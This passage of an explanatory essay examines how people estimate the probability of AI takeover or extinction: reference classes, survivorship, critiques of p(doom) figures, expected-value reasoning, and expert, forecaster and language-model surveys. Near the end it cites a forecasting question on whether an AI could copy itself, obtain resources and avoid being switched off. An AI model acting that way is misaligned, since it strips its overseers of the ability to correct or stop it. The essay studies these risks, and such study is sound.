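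A trend line based on deaths caused by AI so far has the same weakness. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal expects that it would give a tiny probability of extinction, but says this would apply only to present technology, while people are worried about future systems.

### Which past cases resemble AGI

The blogger Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) gives two reference classes that lead to opposite conclusions. The first is the roughly one hundred major inventions people have made since they began farming. Humanity has survived all of them, which suggests a base rate of about 0%. The second is the dozen or so times that one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one. Each time, the newer species wiped out the older one, which suggests a base rate of about 100%. Laplace's rule of succession would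 make these figures about 1% and 93%.

Alexander doesn't believe the 100% figure. He wanted to show that anyone can answer one base rate with another, which some bloggers call "reference class tennis". To choose between base rates, you need an argument about which past cases are more like AGI.

AGI resembles both inventions and new species. Like other inventions, it would come from people who can test it and fix its faults. Unlike a car or a light bulb, it might make plans of its own and compete with us for resources, as a new species might. The species class is also an imperfect match, because some of the older species probably evolved into the newer ones instead of losing to them, and none of them designed its successor.

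You could give each class some weight. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that AGI would be like an ordinary invention and a 10% chance that it would be like a competing species:

90% × 1% + 10% × 93% = 10.2%

Almost all of this risk comes from the reference class that seemed less likely to apply. So even someone who thinks AGI is probably just another tool has to say how sure they are, and they can't work that out from the record of past tools.

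A base rate can also be almost always right and still be a poor guide. In Zvi's *Rock is Strong*, a reply to another of Alexander's posts, a security guard works in a building that almost nobody wants to rob. The noises he hears are almost always the wind, so he stops checking. If there is one noise a night and one robbery every ten years, he is right about 99.97% of the time, but he misses the robberies he was hired to catch.

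### Survivors can only observe survival

Anyone who checks the historical record will find that no technology has ended humanity, however dangerous technology is, because nobody would be left to check if one had. Suppose each of 50 technologies had a 5% chance of ending humanity. Humanity would have about an 8% chance of surviving them all, but the survivors would see the same record as people in a world where technology is harmless.

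Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. Someone who survives a firing squad couldn't have observed their own death, but they should still suspect that the soldiers meant to miss. Similarly, our survival is much more likely if past technologies were harmless, so it is some evidence that they were.

This effect also hides only the disasters that leave no survivors. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, we would expect some of them to have killed a tenth or half of humanity, and none has. People who lived through an AI takeover could still record it, so the survivorship reply is stronger for extinction than for takeover.

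### What failed predictions show

A danger that never materialised may still have been real. If five independent dangers each had a 10% chance of ending civilisation, there was a 59% chance that none of them would. So our survival disproves the claim that nuclear war was certain to kill everyone by now, but not the claim that it had a 10% chance of doing so. Some warnings may also have helped prevent what they predicted. An article in Palladium argues that the popularity of doom predictions needs explaining, but acknowledges that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately.

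A narrower version of the argument counts only predictions about AI. Casey Mock, whom Marcus quotes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), writes that the forecasts of people worried about AI have been wrong "nearly without exception". The writer Freddie deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (2026), points to the wild predictions that eminent scientists made about the Human Genome Project, and says he will believe extreme claims about AI only when someone can show him the effects now. This is a good rule for claims about what AI can do today, but nobody could use it to prevent a takeover, because by the time the effects could be shown it would be too late to act.

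Sceptics have made failed predictions too. In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that larger models would solve problems like adding one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could solve them, as Alexander points out in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated language models, according to ITHome's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a Chinese news report. These mistakes were about how capable AI would become, so they are a reason to raise the probability of AGI, but not of a takeover given AGI.

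In September 2026, 42 mathematicians wrote to the president of the Royal Society about AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, raised the question "haven't we heard this before?" and answered that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing. He gave no probability. Rapid development is a reason to treat AI differently from past technologies, though it doesn't by itself show that people would lose control.

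### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against every number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the trouble goes beyond choosing a reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody can justify any figure well enough for a government to act on it. In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, deduction or subjective judgement, and all three fail for extinction by AI. They republished the essay in October 2026 and said that the latest figures were no more rigorous.

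Induction means reasoning from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to predict this way, but even Greece leaving the euro, which no country had done, would have resembled other failed negotiations and broken agreements. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps us predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

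Deduction means working out the probability from a model of how the world works. For a catastrophic asteroid impact, this requires knowing how often large impacts happen and how large one must be to fill the sky with dust and ruin farming worldwide. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can estimate how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, and extend the pattern to impacts larger than anyone has seen. Researchers can work out the size needed from nuclear weapons test data and some physics. Combining the two results gives a probability for a catastrophe that humans have never experienced.

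We have no model for AI like the one for asteroid impacts, because the outcome depends on inventions and political decisions. Some researchers, including Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, estimate how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind such estimates much shakier than those about asteroids, and the estimates don't address loss of control. A reader commented under the essay that we can ask how likely an asteroid impact is if nobody tries to prevent it. It's hard to ask the same about AI, because companies try to make AI controllable as part of making a good product.

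That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Harford reports that even Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. A forecaster's good record on other questions isn't enough reason to trust their estimate on this one. You wouldn't prepare for aliens to land within a year just because someone who was good at calling elections predicted it.

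Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster can have a good record and still habitually exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident of telling them apart under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A better test would need far fewer. If both forecast the same thousand events, all with true probabilities below 1%, the exaggerator would expect ten to happen, but only about five would. This test could reveal the exaggeration, but it wouldn't show that anyone's forecasting skill extends to extinction by AI.

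Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the source of a probability estimate matters because a government has to justify limits on people's freedom with reasons those people could accept. If it stops companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, those who lose out are entitled to an explanation, and "an expert said 10%" isn't one. Policymakers may also disagree about what a number means. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was about a thousand times too high for that label.

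Their claim is narrower than the essay's title might suggest. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and Narayanan himself advises a project that surveys experts about AI's progress. They also accept that one can in principle give a probability to a unique event. They want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

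Another reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident of that last claim if the forecasts are so unreliable. You can sometimes know that something raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is. A doctor can tell you that smoking will raise your chance of a heart attack without knowing what that chance is. But the doctor has evidence about smokers. Narayanan and Kapoor would need evidence or an argument about AI restrictions, which they left for a later essay.

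### Other objections to the numbers

The software engineer Jake Gold argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that when Anthropic's head of alignment science says "10%", most people assume it's an expert estimate, even though no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI.

In her 2026 book *Prophecy*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz writes that the predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She told The Irish Times that panic over them raises the risk, because frightened people may give more power to anyone who promises safety. According to a notice from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, her wider view is that predictions are often instruments of power and can be self-fulfilling. These are reasons to be careful about publishing a forecast, but a harmful forecast can still be accurate. Véliz also thinks the lower of two forecasts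 she discusses is "probably closer" to the truth, so she can't believe that we are completely clueless.

Harford, an economist, asks what the forecasts are for. People make predictions for small talk, for attention, to build a reputation or, in some cases, to survive. In a story he takes from Véliz's book, King Louis XI planned to execute his astrologer but first asked the man when he would die. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king.

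Even an accurate forecast may not improve anyone's decisions. Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what form that computing would take. The company could have forecast demand perfectly and still missed the move to laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government can't tell from a 10% probability of extinction whether to worry about stolen models, badly tested models or a race between companies.

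### Refusing a number doesn't make the risk low

The fallacy in the title of Alexander's 2023 post is the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "so it'll be fine". He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of fire or the printing press, and that we should go ahead with it. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would conclude that the ship was safe just because they didn't know what to expect from it.

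If you estimate the risk by counting the things the aliens might do, the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities, as it does with an AI's possible goals. Listing a hundred things, only one of which is killing us, doesn't show that the risk is 1%. Alexander's own rule, that you should give 50% to a statement you know nothing about, has a similar problem. It gives a 50% chance each that the aliens are hostile, that they are traders and that the ship is empty. These can't all be right, so total ignorance doesn't support 50% any better than 1%.

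Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, and by June 2026 he had lowered it to 20%, according to ITHome. He says these figures come from having thought about the question a lot, not from ignorance. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that such figures are what they mean by subjective guesses.

They don't commit the safe uncertainty fallacy, since they never say that AI will be fine. The harder question for them is what a government should do while nobody can justify a number, because leaving AI alone is also a choice. Suppose a regulation would halve the risk of a catastrophe that the government considers 1,000 times as bad as the cost of the regulation. The regulation is then worth passing if the risk is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it never states a probability.

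This also means a government may not need a precise figure. If the threshold is 0.2%, it makes no difference whether the risk is 2% or 17%. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* thought these two figures call for very similar responses.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, defends using probabilities in policy. One of her reasons is that they let people check who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI progress are useful. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, in which a probability is a person's degree of belief and can be assigned to anything, including a unique event. But Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still deny that one person's degree of belief is a good enough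 reason to restrict someone else.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor say the people who want restrictions do, because restrictions limit freedom. However, governments often put the burden on the other side. A drug company, for example, has to show that its product is safe before selling it. Whether an AI company is more like a drug company or a publisher is a political question, and the answer doesn't change how likely a takeover is.

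### Eight million expected lives

When the stakes are large enough, even a small change in probability seems worth a lot of effort. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed in 2026 to advise an AI safety institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman, who had co-written the taxonomy of ways AI could kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they should surely do it, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. He emphasises that he is very uncertain about the risk and isn't trying to persuade anyone of a particular figure.

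With about 8.3 billion people alive, the calculation is:

0.1% × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million

The 0.1% must mean 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 5% to 4.9%. Cutting a 5% risk by 0.1% of its value, to 4.995%, would save only about 415,000 lives in expectation.

Critics of such reasoning object that nobody measured the 0.1%. Replacing it with one in a million still gives 8,300 expected lives, more than enough to justify a small institute. If you also count a quadrillion people who might live in the future, even a one-in-a-billion change in probability is worth a million expected lives. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe, because the reward is infinite. Someone who accepts such arguments can end up doing whatever is asked by the person who describes the largest catastrophe.

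It can be reasonable to act on a small probability. A seat belt has well under a one in a million chance of saving your life on any one journey, but it's worth wearing because it takes almost no effort and the accident statistics are good. In Gowers's example, the risk of extinction might be quite large, and the 0.1% is only the effect of one group's work on that risk. The weakness is that we have no statistics to show that the work would have this effect.

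We may not even know whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. Suppose it has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, it saves about 1.7 million lives. If the two chances are swapped, it causes about 1.7 million deaths on average. Nobody can estimate the effects of AI policy that precisely, so we can't decide whether to adopt the policy from the size of the stakes alone. It would help to have a good reason to expect the policy to work, such as evidence that it would make dangerous behaviour easier to detect.

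### Improbable, unquantifiable and ignorable

An event is improbable if its probability is low. It is unquantifiable if nobody can justify a number that reasonable people would have to take seriously. It is ignorable if doing something about it isn't worth the cost. People in this debate often slide from one of these to another, though they can come apart:

| Event | Improbable? | Can anyone justify a number? | Can we ignore it? |
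|---|---|---|---|
| A meteorite hits you tomorrow | yes | roughly | yes |
| A huge asteroid hits Earth this century | yes | yes | no, because looking for asteroids is cheap |
| The Four Horsemen arrive this century | yes | no | yes |
| The approaching alien starship is hostile | unknown | no | no |

Sceptics use base rates to argue that an AI takeover is improbable. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the probability of extinction by AI can't be quantified. A sceptic can't consistently use both arguments, because if no past cases resemble AI closely enough to justify a figure of 10%, none can justify a figure of 0.1% either.

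Neither argument shows that the risk can be ignored. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* (2026) calls the probabilities "bullshitting and spitballing", but warns against reflexively dismissing the danger, because developers are rapidly advancing a technology that often does things they didn't intend. The article quotes Marcus, who thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon, but found the warning plausible and thought it shouldn't be laughed off.

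How much evidence a government needs depends on what it plans to do. Someone who can only place the risk of a catastrophe between 0.1% and 20% should still support a measure that is worthwhile at 0.1%, which might include making companies report serious AI accidents, and oppose one that isn't worthwhile even at 20%. A long ban on advanced AI might be worthwhile at 20% but not at 0.1%, in which case the range doesn't settle whether to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible would then reject the ban. The reader who challenged them on restrictions replied that policies should also help if the risk is high, and a policy of leaving AI alone might fail that test.

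## What surveys and forecasting panels report, and why they differ

Researchers have asked several large groups for the probability of a catastrophe from AI, despite the objection that nobody can justify such a number. Typical answers range from about 0.1% to over 50%. Part of that range reflects real disagreement. The rest arises because the groups answered different questions, and because people who volunteer for a survey about AI may think differently from those who don't.

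### The main estimates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts alone, argued about them in teams and then revised them. Karger and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The median forecasts for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 2.1% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

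AI Impacts surveys a much larger group of researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. Katja Grace, who also collected counterarguments to the case for AI risk, has led the survey four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The 1,321 who answered one version of the question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives that round's median as 10% and its mean as 18.3% for the same question.

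The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The panel estimated how likely an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity would be in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at thinking and physical work by then.

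Two smaller projects reused AI Impacts' question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put it to the audience at a talk at Harvard, and Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put it to 241 AI models.

| Source, with date of answers | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Condition | Result |
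|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | superforecasters; AI experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | none | medians 0.38%; 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | superforecasters; AI experts | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | none | medians 2.1%; 12% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | 11 sceptics; 11 worried participants | existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | none | medians 0.12%; 20% |
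| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | none | none | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | none | none | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2030; 2050; 2100 | slow progress to 2030 | medians 0.08%; 1%; 2% |
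| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2030; 2050; 2100 | rapid progress to 2030 | medians 1%; 5%; 10% |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | 89 people at a talk | extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | none | developers proceed largely unimpeded | mean 50.5% before the talk, 56.9% after |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook, 2026 | AI systems | AI kills about a billion people | 2030; 2050 | none stated | under 0.5%; under 5% |
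| Kauk, November 2026 | 241 AI models | extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | none | none | median 10%, mean 10.2% |

None of these events is exactly an AI takeover. AI Impacts' wording comes closest, because it covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. A question about killing a tenth of humanity leaves out any takeover in which few people die.

### What a few words can do

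In 2023 AI Impacts asked a different group of its respondents a narrower question, how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome. Their median answer was 10% and their mean was 19.4%, both higher than for the general question. The narrower outcome can't be more probable, because every catastrophe from loss of control over AI is also a catastrophe from AI. People who thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller made the same mistake. Naming a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine, and so made it seem more likely.

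Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported in the peer-reviewed version that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the survey question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A newspaper could therefore have written either "most AI researchers" or "a minority of AI researchers" by choosing which wording to cite.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a broader objection, that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. A survey of over 4,000 AI researchers described by Portfolio gives this some support, since only 3% put existential risk first when they could name any concern. But researchers who worry more about other things can still give a sensible estimate of the chance of extinction when asked. AI Impacts' respondents had similar priorities. In the 2024 round, 83% were substantially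 or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

"Catastrophe" can also mean much less than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic, and its list of 24 AI risks includes unemployment and environmental harm. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers. The 272 experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if people carried on as usual, and gave five risks more than 10% even with practical countermeasures. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of over a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, dying over the same period at only 0.08% to 1%.

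The institute's panel also considered a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Most forecasters expected such disasters to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts here, which suggests that they think serious harm from AI is likely but doubt that it could grow to the scale of extinction.

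A forecast can also depend on what the forecaster expects governments to do. The median expert and the median superforecaster on the panel both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panellists thought smaller disasters would prompt governments to require protections before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity. The audience at Harvard, by contrast, had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which should raise its estimates.

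### Who answers, and who doesn't

AI Impacts sent its 2024 survey to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* raised the obvious worry about earlier surveys of this kind, that the least speculative researchers may think the whole subject is stupid and never reply. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If the missing 90% would have given 1% on average, the mean for everyone invited would be:

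10% × 18.3% + 90% × 1% ≈ 2.7%

If the missing researchers think like those who answered, the figure stays at 18.3%. We can't tell from the survey how similar their views are. But the question about extinction doesn't seem to have put people off. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 respondents, and 1,489 of them answered some version of that question. Any bias therefore comes mostly from who agreed to take part. Grace, who defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, thinks misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey.

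The invitation list also probably under-represented staff at the leading AI companies, because it consisted of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and those companies now publish less there. This could bias the result in either direction, since their staff know the most capable systems best but have also chosen to build them.

Self-selection is much stronger in collections of interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series in which the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving gave his 50% estimate in the series, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it admits that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say and that safety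 team members are over-represented. The interviews are evidence that some insiders are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate what share.

Rounding can also make a small change in opinion look large. People asked for a probability tend to answer 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and hardly anyone says 7%. Suppose 51 people out of 101 answer 5% or less and the other 50 answer 10% or more. The median is 5%. If one person then moves from 5% to 10%, the median doubles. Something like this may have happened between AI Impacts' last two survey rounds, because the median went from 5% to 10% while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The later round still gives some evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show that researchers' concern doubled.

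The researchers are also more divided than an average shows. Hanania points out that in the 2024 round, a quarter gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that an outsider can usually trust an expert consensus, but that there isn't one here. That's fair, and it applies to reassuring claims as well as alarming ones. If half of a group of engineers thought a bridge had at least a 10% chance of collapsing, most people would stay off it without waiting for the other half to agree.

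### What 241 language models add

Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to AI models from 33 developers and asked each model for a probability, a range and the most likely cause. The models agreed with one another far more than researchers do. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for researchers in 2023. The models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

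Kauk says that the models' answers do not amount to a consensus among 241 independent forecasters, because the models have probably learned from the same published surveys, and developers have trained them in similar ways. About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

The effect of such overlap can be drastic. If every pair of forecasts has a correlation r, then N forecasts carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

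N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With 241 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, which is an invented figure, the answer is about two.

Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. This could mean that more capable models estimate the danger more accurately, or only that their estimates reflect more of what worried people have written. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its best estimate, though it raised the top of its range.

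AI systems also don't always answer 10%. Their forecasts in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook are much lower, but they are for a different event that must happen by a set date, so AI forecasts, like human ones, depend on the question.

### When forecasters expect AGI

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary even more with the definition. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which there is a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks others when it will be possible to automate every occupation.

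| Who answered, and when | What has to be possible | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2059 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
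| AI researchers, 2023 | machines take over every occupation | 2116 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | machines take over every occupation | 2098 |

In the 2024 survey, the forecast date for machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people is 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task, 2042. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every occupation" makes respondents think of nurses and judges, while "every task" makes them think of whatever AI has just learned to do. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the researchers' forecast should also mention 2098.

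In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast when AGI would arrive, with AGI defined as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. An expert who held both median views would therefore give AGI by 2050 a probability of 80% × 50% = 40%, rather than the 50% that a median date usually implies.

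Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers. The pollsters defined AGI more loosely, as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. By that definition, 22.3% of the researchers said that AGI already exists, and only 3.9% thought it impossible.

### Forecasters' record on AI

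Forecasters have no track record on human extinction that could show whom to trust. Waiting until 2100 would hardly help. If AI has killed everyone by then, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it hasn't, the result will favour the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament over the experts by a factor of only 1.03, because the superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%.

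Forecasts of AI progress can be checked, and the questions have mostly resolved in favour of faster progress. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across this question and three others about AI benchmarks, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Kestin and Soares note that AI succeeded at the Olympiad over a decade earlier than Metaculus forecasters had expected in 2021.

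The dates in AI Impacts' surveys show the same surprise. Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence shrank from 45 years to 18, which moved the expected date 19 years earlier. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which one group's expected date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its current expert panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

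These mistakes mostly concern whether and when AGI arrives. Correcting them can't much change an estimate of the risk of a takeover by late in the century. Someone who gives AGI by 2100 an 80% chance and then becomes certain of it should multiply their estimate by 1.25, if they still think AGI would be equally dangerous. The correction could be much larger for a deadline such as 2035, because they may have given AGI only a few percent chance of arriving by then.

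But speed can also affect how dangerous AGI would be. The median expert on the institute's panel gave AI a 10% chance of killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Someone who accepts both figures, considers only these two scenarios and thinks rapid progress is 20% likely would put the overall risk at 3.6%. If events persuaded them that rapid progress was 60% likely, their estimate would rise to 6.8%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both said that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for laws and society to adapt. The underestimates are therefore a reason for many forecasters to raise their risk estimates somewhat. They don't justify replacing the superforecasters' figure with the highest one available, since forecasters who were wrong about mathematics competitions could still be right about whether people would keep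 control.

Forecasts are also hard to score because a question's wording can exclude events similar to the one it describes. Two days after the panel's survey closed, on June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this because the panel had been asked about restrictions on an initial release, and Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who had correctly expected governments to step in would therefore have received no credit.

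### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worriers

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why the two sides disagree. They read each other's arguments, discussed them for eight weeks and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

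By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved far towards the other, so it is unlikely that they disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's good arguments.

The worried group's estimate is about 167 times the sceptics', and differences over when powerful AI would arrive explain almost none of this gap. The median sceptic already gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, so even if the worried group had been certain of it, the difference would account for a factor of only 1.1. The remaining factor of at least 150 comes from what each side expected to happen by 2100 once such AI existed. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises also disagreed with him mainly about what would happen after powerful AI arrived.

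That larger part of the gap includes the disagreement about how long AI would take to go from matching humans to far exceeding them. The sceptics expected people to adapt during that period. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. But this question covered a wider range of bad outcomes as well as a longer period, so we can't attribute all of the closer agreement to the longer period.

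The institute concluded that the gap came from differences in long-term expectations and in general outlook, and much less from differences in expectations about the next few years. It used "outlook" to mean habits of thought that apply to more than AI, such as how far to trust theoretical arguments about unprecedented events. Sceptics tended to want strong evidence before expecting such a dramatic break with the past. The study didn't measure how much of the gap came from outlook, and it is hard to see how it could, because a person's outlook influences what they expect AI to do.

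The most useful question they found was whether, by 2030, independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being switched off. The institute expected the answer to close only about one of the 20 percentage points between the groups. Percentage points can understate how much a sceptic's view has changed, because a rise from 0.12% to 1.2% is a tenfold increase but narrows the gap by only about one point.

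### Finding questions worth asking

The answer to a good question about the near future should change your mind. The institute tested a method for finding such questions, which it called conditional trees. In an interview, an expert names an event that would greatly change their estimate of the risk from AI. The expert then supposes that this event has happened and names a later one that would change the estimate again, and so on, so the answers form a branching tree. The team interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions.

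To compare two questions, you need to know how far each is expected to move a forecast. Take someone who gives extinction by AI a 5% chance, with figures invented for the example:

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI evade shutdown outside a test by 2030? | 20% | 13% | 3% | 3.2 points |
| Does AI beat a certain benchmark by 2030? | 50% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 0.2 points |

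The weighted average of the two possible risks is 5% in each row, as the law of total probability requires. If it weren't, the forecaster could predict which way their estimate would move on average, and should move it now. The first question is 16 times as informative as the second, even though its answer is probably "no".

Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts for the real questions. On average, the questions from the trees that would be settled by 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Eight people is a very small sample, and people who are already worried about AI might find different questions informative. But the result suggests that much of the effort on forecasting sites has gone into questions that could hardly change anyone's view of the risk.

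### What public figures disagree about

The adversarial collaboration took a few volunteers months of work. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead looked for the sources of disagreement in existing interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these by whether they concerned present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. They then used the models to compare optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and find conflicting premises.

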